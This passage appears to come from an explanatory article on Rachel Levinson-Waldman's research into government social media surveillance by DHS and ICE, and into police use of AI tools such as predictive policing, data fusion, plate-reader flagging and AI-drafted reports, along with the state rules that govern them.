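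One ICE official defended the checks by saying "you never know", since social media might one day reveal someone whom government databases had missed. The CIA made a similar argument for keeping everything, and this reasoning would justify almost any programme, however poor its results.

Officials also used social media to watch critics of immigration policy. A CBP list from January 2019 named 59 people connected with migrant caravans, 40 of them identified as US citizens, and included pictures from their social media profiles. In the Brennan Center's *Government Expands Social Media Surveillance with Little Evidence of Effectiveness* (2019), Levinson-Waldman called on Congress to oversee the programmes and make DHS release more information about them.

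### Automated reading

At least three of the four agencies were using software to analyse posts. Patel and colleagues argued that the software was not accurate enough. The best tools for judging the meaning of text were right about 80 percent of the time, and other highly rated ones 70 to 75 percent. One program classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!!" as Danish with 99.9 percent confidence. A police department searching for bomb threats found posts praising pizza as "bomb".

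Those figures describe software from 2019 and earlier, and the 20 to 30 percent figure is no longer a good guide to how a modern system would perform. Current language models interpret slang, dialect and foreign languages far more accurately, and are unlikely to make either of these mistakes. They can still misinterpret irony or a private joke when the meaning depends on something outside the text.

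Interpreting posts more accurately answers much of the 2019 argument. It might even have helped a British tourist in 2012, when border officers in Los Angeles misread his tweet that he was going to "destroy America", slang for partying, and turned him away.

The study found that DHS often asked officers to search for "national security" risks without publicly defining them. In comments to a federal privacy board, the Brennan Center (2022) noted that the government also had no consistent definition of "domestic violent extremism," which a DHS review had already acknowledged. A language model could probably apply a clear written standard more consistently than thousands of officers. With a vague standard, it would have to guess which opinions its users consider dangerous, and could repeat that guess millions of times.

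Understanding a post also does not reveal whether its author will become violent. More than 50 technologists made this objection to an ICE plan to predict terrorism and other crimes, according to the Brennan Center's *Federal Government Social Media Surveillance, Explained* (2022). False alarms would far outnumber the few real cases, as with the data mining that Levinson-Waldman criticised in 2013. If a system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 15 million visa applicants a year, it would produce 15,000 false alarms annually.

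Being watched also deters people from speaking, whether or not the watcher understands them. Patel and colleagues cited a study in which awareness or fear of government surveillance had a substantial chilling effect on internet users, both among US Muslims and more broadly. Accurate software could make this worse, because an agency that can easily understand everyone's posts has less reason to monitor only suspects.

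### The suit over fake accounts

The Brennan Center began asking DHS in 2018 for records on how its officers used social media. It wanted a form called the Social Media Operational Use Template, which DHS agencies submit to the department's privacy office for approval before using social media for their work. In its request, the Brennan Center (2020) cited a January 2017 document on ICE's record-keeping that named the form.

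DHS did not hand over the records, and the Center sued in federal court in New York. Levinson-Waldman's visible role in the suit was modest. The complaint (Brennan Center, 2020) cites her writing on how ICE and other DHS agencies mine social media, but a lawyer the Center had retained brought the case.

The suit produced more than 3,000 pages, according to the Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal Widespread Use of Fake Social Media Accounts by DHS* (2023). They included 35 templates, 14 of which let officers hide their connection to DHS. Of those 14, 12 explicitly permitted fake accounts, as The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets* reported. The true number could be higher, because DHS blacked out parts of the documents.

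Some of this was conventional undercover work. According to ICE's template, its agents often need to pose as criminals and befriend the people they are investigating. From 2017 to 2019, ICE agents also ran social media profiles for a fake university and its supposed staff in a sting against visa fraud. CBP's "masked monitoring" is harder to defend as conventional undercover work, because officers could also use it for general "operational awareness".

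DHS replied that it was "committed to protecting individuals' privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties" and that it used technology to investigate terrorism, cross-border crime, trafficking on the dark web and threats to infrastructure. These are good reasons to let some officers work under false names, but they do not prevent an officer from using one to watch a lawful protest. The templates show what DHS allowed but not how often officers did it.

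When USCIS disclosed its own use of fictitious profiles in 2019, it had offered some safeguards, including regular audits. Mana Azarmi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nextgov (*DHS is Using Fake Social Media Profiles to Investigate Immigrants*, 2019) that the public could not judge these safeguards without seeing the training and rules behind them.

DHS may since have gone further. *Leaked Files Show DHS 'Masked Engagement' Authorizes Covert Social-Media Interaction*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, describes a policy that lets staff use aliases to befriend people and join private groups. Masked monitoring had not allowed direct contact. A summary of leaked files is weak evidence, but the change would matter because officers could see posts that people had deliberately kept from the public.

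### New Zealand

In 2024 Levinson-Waldman studied the same subject in New Zealand as an Ian Axford Fellow at the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator. *Social media monitoring* (Levinson-Waldman, 2024), a summary of the resulting report, defines monitoring as almost any official use of social media other than public education or outreach. That would include a welfare official looking up a claimant on Facebook or a detective following a gang on social media.

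Levinson-Waldman found that social media posts are easy to misread in either direction. Officials may take a joke for a threat, but white supremacist groups also use jokes to attract people and disguise their intentions. Her summary, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Social media monitoring*, also warns that monitoring can discourage personal and political expression, citing Helen Winkelmann, now New Zealand's chief justice. Her concerns about American agencies therefore also applied in New Zealand, which has different privacy laws and a dedicated regulator.

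### ICE and continuous monitoring

By 2019 ICE was moving from one-off checks to continuous monitoring. Patel and colleagues described an ICE plan to follow the social media activity of 10,000 foreign visitors the agency considered "high risk". The company Giant Oak analysed social media for ICE and ranked people who might have overstayed their visas, so that officers knew whom to pursue first.

ICE kept buying social media monitoring tools. In a December 2021 records request, the Brennan Center (2021) identified three ICE contracts for products from ShadowDragon, which sells such software. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, DHS officials had said they wanted outside help with monitoring. In August 2022, the Center sued DHS and ICE for records on tools from ShadowDragon and two other companies. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2022), Levinson-Waldman and José Guillermo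 Gutiérrez said the tools would threaten privacy and free speech while "making scant contributions to national security".

In 2025 ICE asked contractors about staffing a team that would search social media around the clock, a plan Levinson-Waldman has written about. ICE wanted leads that would help officers find people to arrest and deport, a more practical justification than the one for the 2016 pilots.

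The pilots tested whether social media could reveal unknown threats, so their poor results show little about its use in finding a particular person, which is easier. In her Howard article, Levinson-Waldman described a fugitive who boasted on Facebook about his life in Cancún. A prosecutor noticed that one of the man's Facebook friends was a former Justice Department official living nearby, and asked the friend to find the fugitive's address. Officers arrested the fugitive a few months later.

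Constant monitoring may well work if ICE mainly wants addresses, so the better objection is that it would also expose relatives, friends and political opponents who are not accused of anything. The Nation reported in 2019 that ICE had used Facebook to track "anti-Trump" protests in New York, including one that a member of Congress had organised. DHS circulated the details widely among its staff, including the number of people who had signed up to attend.

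## Police use of AI and her public commentary

Plate readers and social media searches become more powerful when software combines their results and picks out people for police to look at. Levinson-Waldman and Ivey Dyson discussed this use of software in *The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing*, a 2025 Brennan Center brief. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article, dates the brief to November 20. A student summary posted on November 25, *Levinson-Waldman & Dyson's "The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing"* (2025), dates it to June 30. The November date is probably correct.

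According to the student summary, Levinson-Waldman and Dyson argue that AI magnifies bias and inaccuracy in policing and encourages departments to collect data in bulk. Departments across the country already use AI to make predictions and analyse social media, without consistent standards. The brief also says that courts and legislatures have not fully dealt with the First and Fourth Amendment problems.

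### Predictive policing

Some predictive policing software uses the times and locations of past crimes to map areas where it forecasts more crime, and commanders send patrols there. The idea is reasonable in principle because, as the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) notes, crime is not randomly distributed.

Police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year, and police patrol the first twice as heavily as the second. Officers catch 20 offences in the first and 10 in the second, so forecasting software rates the first as twice as risky. If the department divides its patrols accordingly, it will probably catch 20 and 10 again the next year, and the forecast will look correct. The Brennan Center makes this objection, warning that such programs "may simply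 recreate historical patterns of biased policing".

The problem is smaller for burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves. But in Brookings' *Data driven policing's threat to our constitutional rights*, Ángel Díaz points out that calls to the police can reflect callers' prejudices about who is dangerous, and sometimes their malice.

Other software tries to predict which people will break the law. In a Florida case that Spitler cites from Díaz, a sheriff's programme used school records and other data to identify a boy as a likely offender, though he had committed no serious offence. Officers began visiting his parents' home unannounced to question him, sometimes several times a day, and the family eventually moved away.

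Spitler treats the case partly as evidence that predictive tools are faulty. One boy's experience can't show how often the software was wrong, but the visits would have been hard to defend even if it was usually right. The sheriff's office used the forecast to question him repeatedly without evidence of a serious crime, when a school could have used it to offer him a counsellor.

### Data fusion

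Data fusion software joins records from many sources so that police can search them together. An officer might enter a name and get back records of the person's car, addresses, social media posts and past contacts with police. According to Spitler, the Brennan Center brief warns that this gives officers unprecedented access to people's private lives, often with no mechanism for oversight.

Hundreds of police departments run real-time crime centres, where staff watch camera feeds and other data from across a city. Many of these centres now use AI software such as Fusus, made by the police technology company Axon, to combine the data, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026).

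Some tools also look for relationships between people. With "convoy analysis", an officer enters a license plate number and the software finds vehicles that travel with that one, according to the Policing Project's *How Policing Agencies Use AI*. Other software maps someone's suspected associates, sometimes using social media. Such tools could help police find a getaway driver, but they could also link two strangers who commute at the same hour or two people who drove to the same protest.

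Levinson-Waldman had already argued in her 2017 article on privacy in public that courts should consider whether police combine technologies. Data fusion makes combining them routine. The Brennan Center calls the possible result a "pervasive dragnet", a fair description of a system that covers everyone on the road. Joined records can also clear people, for example by showing that a suspect's car was across town during a robbery. The privacy objection is stronger for open-ended searches of people police do not suspect than for checks of a suspect's alibi.

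### From a plate reader to a traffic stop

A US Border Patrol programme shows how police can get from data to action. Associated Press reporters revealed it in 2025, and Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes how it works:

1. License plate readers record passing cars, and the agency stores the results.
2. AI software scans the records for driving patterns that it classes as suspicious.
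3. The software flags a car.
4. An officer pulls the car over.

Laperruque also cites an account that Jay Stanley of the ACLU published in October 2026. In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be with the FBI stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious.

Laperruque calls this "synthetic suspicion", meaning that AI creates the justification for a police action. Ordinarily, police can stop a car if they reasonably suspect a crime or see a traffic violation. The government has a precedent in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop based on several facts that had innocent explanations, including the driver's choice of a back road that smugglers used. Software arguably builds suspicion the same way, with more data.

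But the agent in *Arvizu* could tell a judge what each fact suggested and why, whereas an officer who knows only that a computer flagged a car can't. If the driver was also speeding, the officer could cite only the speeding, and the driver's lawyer might never learn about the software.

The woman's account does not show how often the flags are wrong. To measure this, agencies could publish the share of flagged stops that uncover a crime, alongside the same figure for stops that officers make on their own judgement. If flagged stops uncovered crimes far more often, the argument for using the flags would be much stronger, but that would not settle whether the agency should store records of everyone's journeys.

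### The case for police AI

Police have more recordings than they can watch. One officer needs two and a half working weeks to review 100 hours of video at normal speed, but AI can search hours of footage in minutes. NPR reports that police say real-time crime centres help them find missing children and look over dangerous scenes before officers go in. Detectives in Cape May County, New Jersey, have used AI to look for missed clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (2026).

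Other AI tools handle police paperwork. The software company Mark43 sells one that drafts police reports from dispatch records and body camera footage, and another that summarises cases for investigators. Wendy Gilbert, a senior vice president at the company, says in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* that the aim is to give responders more time to serve their communities.

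Police departments are short of staff. In a 2025 survey by the police news site Police1, around 75 percent of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). This helps explain why departments want help, but it isn't evidence that AI provides it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* claims only that if AI greatly cuts the time officers spend on reports, it could make policing cheaper or free officers for other work.

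Some departments are starting with tasks that do not involve choosing suspects. The police in Montgomery County, Maryland, are considering AI for translation, transcription, report writing and non-emergency calls. Mistakes in these tasks can still hurt someone, but an officer can often check the result against a recording.

Checking is harder when AI names a suspect. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Stateline that police may soon put all their data into an AI model, ask who the most likely suspect is, and then work backwards to see if the answer is right. "We've never started with an answer," Ferguson said. That is somewhat overstated, since a match in a DNA database also gives detectives a name before they have other evidence. But a laboratory can check the match by testing a new sample from the suspect, and there is no equally simple way to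 check a suspicion that software has assembled from camera footage, old case files and social media.

### Human review and audit logs

Vendors respond to such worries mainly by requiring officers to review and approve what the software produces and by keeping an audit log of who used it and how. "AI should increase accountability, not reduce it," said Zach Barden, who leads AI products at Mark43.

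This overlaps with Levinson-Waldman's 2013 report, which called for regular audits of federal data systems. A complete log makes such audits much easier. In *AI in Law Enforcement* (2025), PORAC, a California association of police officers, also sees a strong need for clear policies. It defends the technology too, citing an officer who ran a photo from a missing children's organisation through face recognition software in 2019 and found matching online ads.

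Logs are most useful against officers who break the rules. One former officer from Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to spying on his wife, a mistress and romantic rivals through Flock Safety's cameras and police databases. Stateline found similar allegations in eight other states. Flock says that misuse is rare and that its permanent logs help investigators find it. However, someone has to read the logs to find misuse, and Flock can count only the cases that people detect.

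Logs are much less useful against searches that a department allows. If its policy lets officers look up everyone who drove to a protest, the log will show a proper search. Levinson-Waldman's main disagreement with the vendors is over these permitted searches. If police departments followed the reasonable-suspicion rule she proposed for federal agencies in 2013, they could not keep a searchable history of every passing car, which is the main thing plate reader vendors sell.

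Human review can fail because an officer may trust the software too much to question it. In 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, published a framework that goes beyond human sign-off. It calls for independent testing of AI systems, enforceable purchasing standards, continued monitoring of performance, and people who can override the systems. Independent testing is particularly important because a reviewer who doesn't know how often a tool is wrong has little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

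Concern about data collection is also bipartisan. *Emerging Technologies in Law Enforcement* (Cochran, 2025), a report for the conservative campaign Right on Crime, lists data collection and aggregation among the concerns about deploying new police technology.

### Rules in the states

State rules are most specific about police reports written with AI. The software typically drafts a report from the transcript of body camera audio, and the officer edits and signs it. Prosecutors may then rely on the report to bring charges.

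An ACLU study found that AI assistance lowered a report from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile on perceived accuracy, according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026). The ACLU concluded that officers seem to see the technology as a step backwards. It also worried that the reports' detail and authoritative tone could make them seem better than human ones. The study measured only perceived accuracy, so it does not show that AI reports contain more errors. Officers who are sceptical of the drafts may check them more carefully, but a juror who reads only the finished report has less reason to be suspicious.

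Until October 2025, when California passed its own law, Utah was the only state that required police to disclose their use of AI in reports, according to The Good Men Project. Both laws also include safeguards for accuracy and oversight. California's law makes departments keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. This is more useful to a defence lawyer than disclosure alone, because the lawyer can compare the two versions and ask the officer about the changes.

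Stateline reported in June 2026 that more than a dozen states had laws on related technologies such as face recognition, drones and plate readers, but that there was no consistent national framework. Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey argue in *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice* (2026) that states should act, partly because wrongful arrests and unconstitutional surveillance have already happened. They also think AI has real benefits and want states to set limits that preserve those benefits.

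State laws still leave a large gap. The Utah and California rules on reports would not have helped the woman on the road trip, who complained about the stop, not the officer's report of it. States have limited power over federal agencies such as the Border Patrol, but they have more control over the local police who operate many of the cameras, and could restrict what those departments collect and share.

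At least 30 cities ended or cancelled license plate reader contracts between early 2025 and February 2026, according to an NPR count that Stateline cited. In June 2026, however, the council in Maui County, Hawaii, approved a $1.7 million expansion of police technology that included AI-supported cameras and drones. Arkansas was building a cloud platform to connect police data across the state.

### Commentary for the press and lawyers

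Levinson-Waldman comments on these developments for both general readers and specialists. Just Security lists 14 items under her name, and HuffPost, Truthout and Government Executive have published contributor biographies of her. She took part in professional debates about police algorithms well before the 2025 brief. In December 2017 she met a task force of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers in Washington, along with Ferguson and the sociologist Sarah Brayne. The association lists her as a witness for its report on data-driven policing, *Garbage In, Gospel Out*.

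In Stateline's June 2026 report, Levinson-Waldman said it was "especially concerning" that AI tools could "supercharge that kind of surveillance and enforcement". The report opens with a protest that police record with a drone, traffic cameras and plate readers, and explains that AI could help them track a participant long afterwards. "Supercharge" is a reasonable word because identifying hundreds of marchers used to take so much work that they had what her 2017 article called structural privacy.
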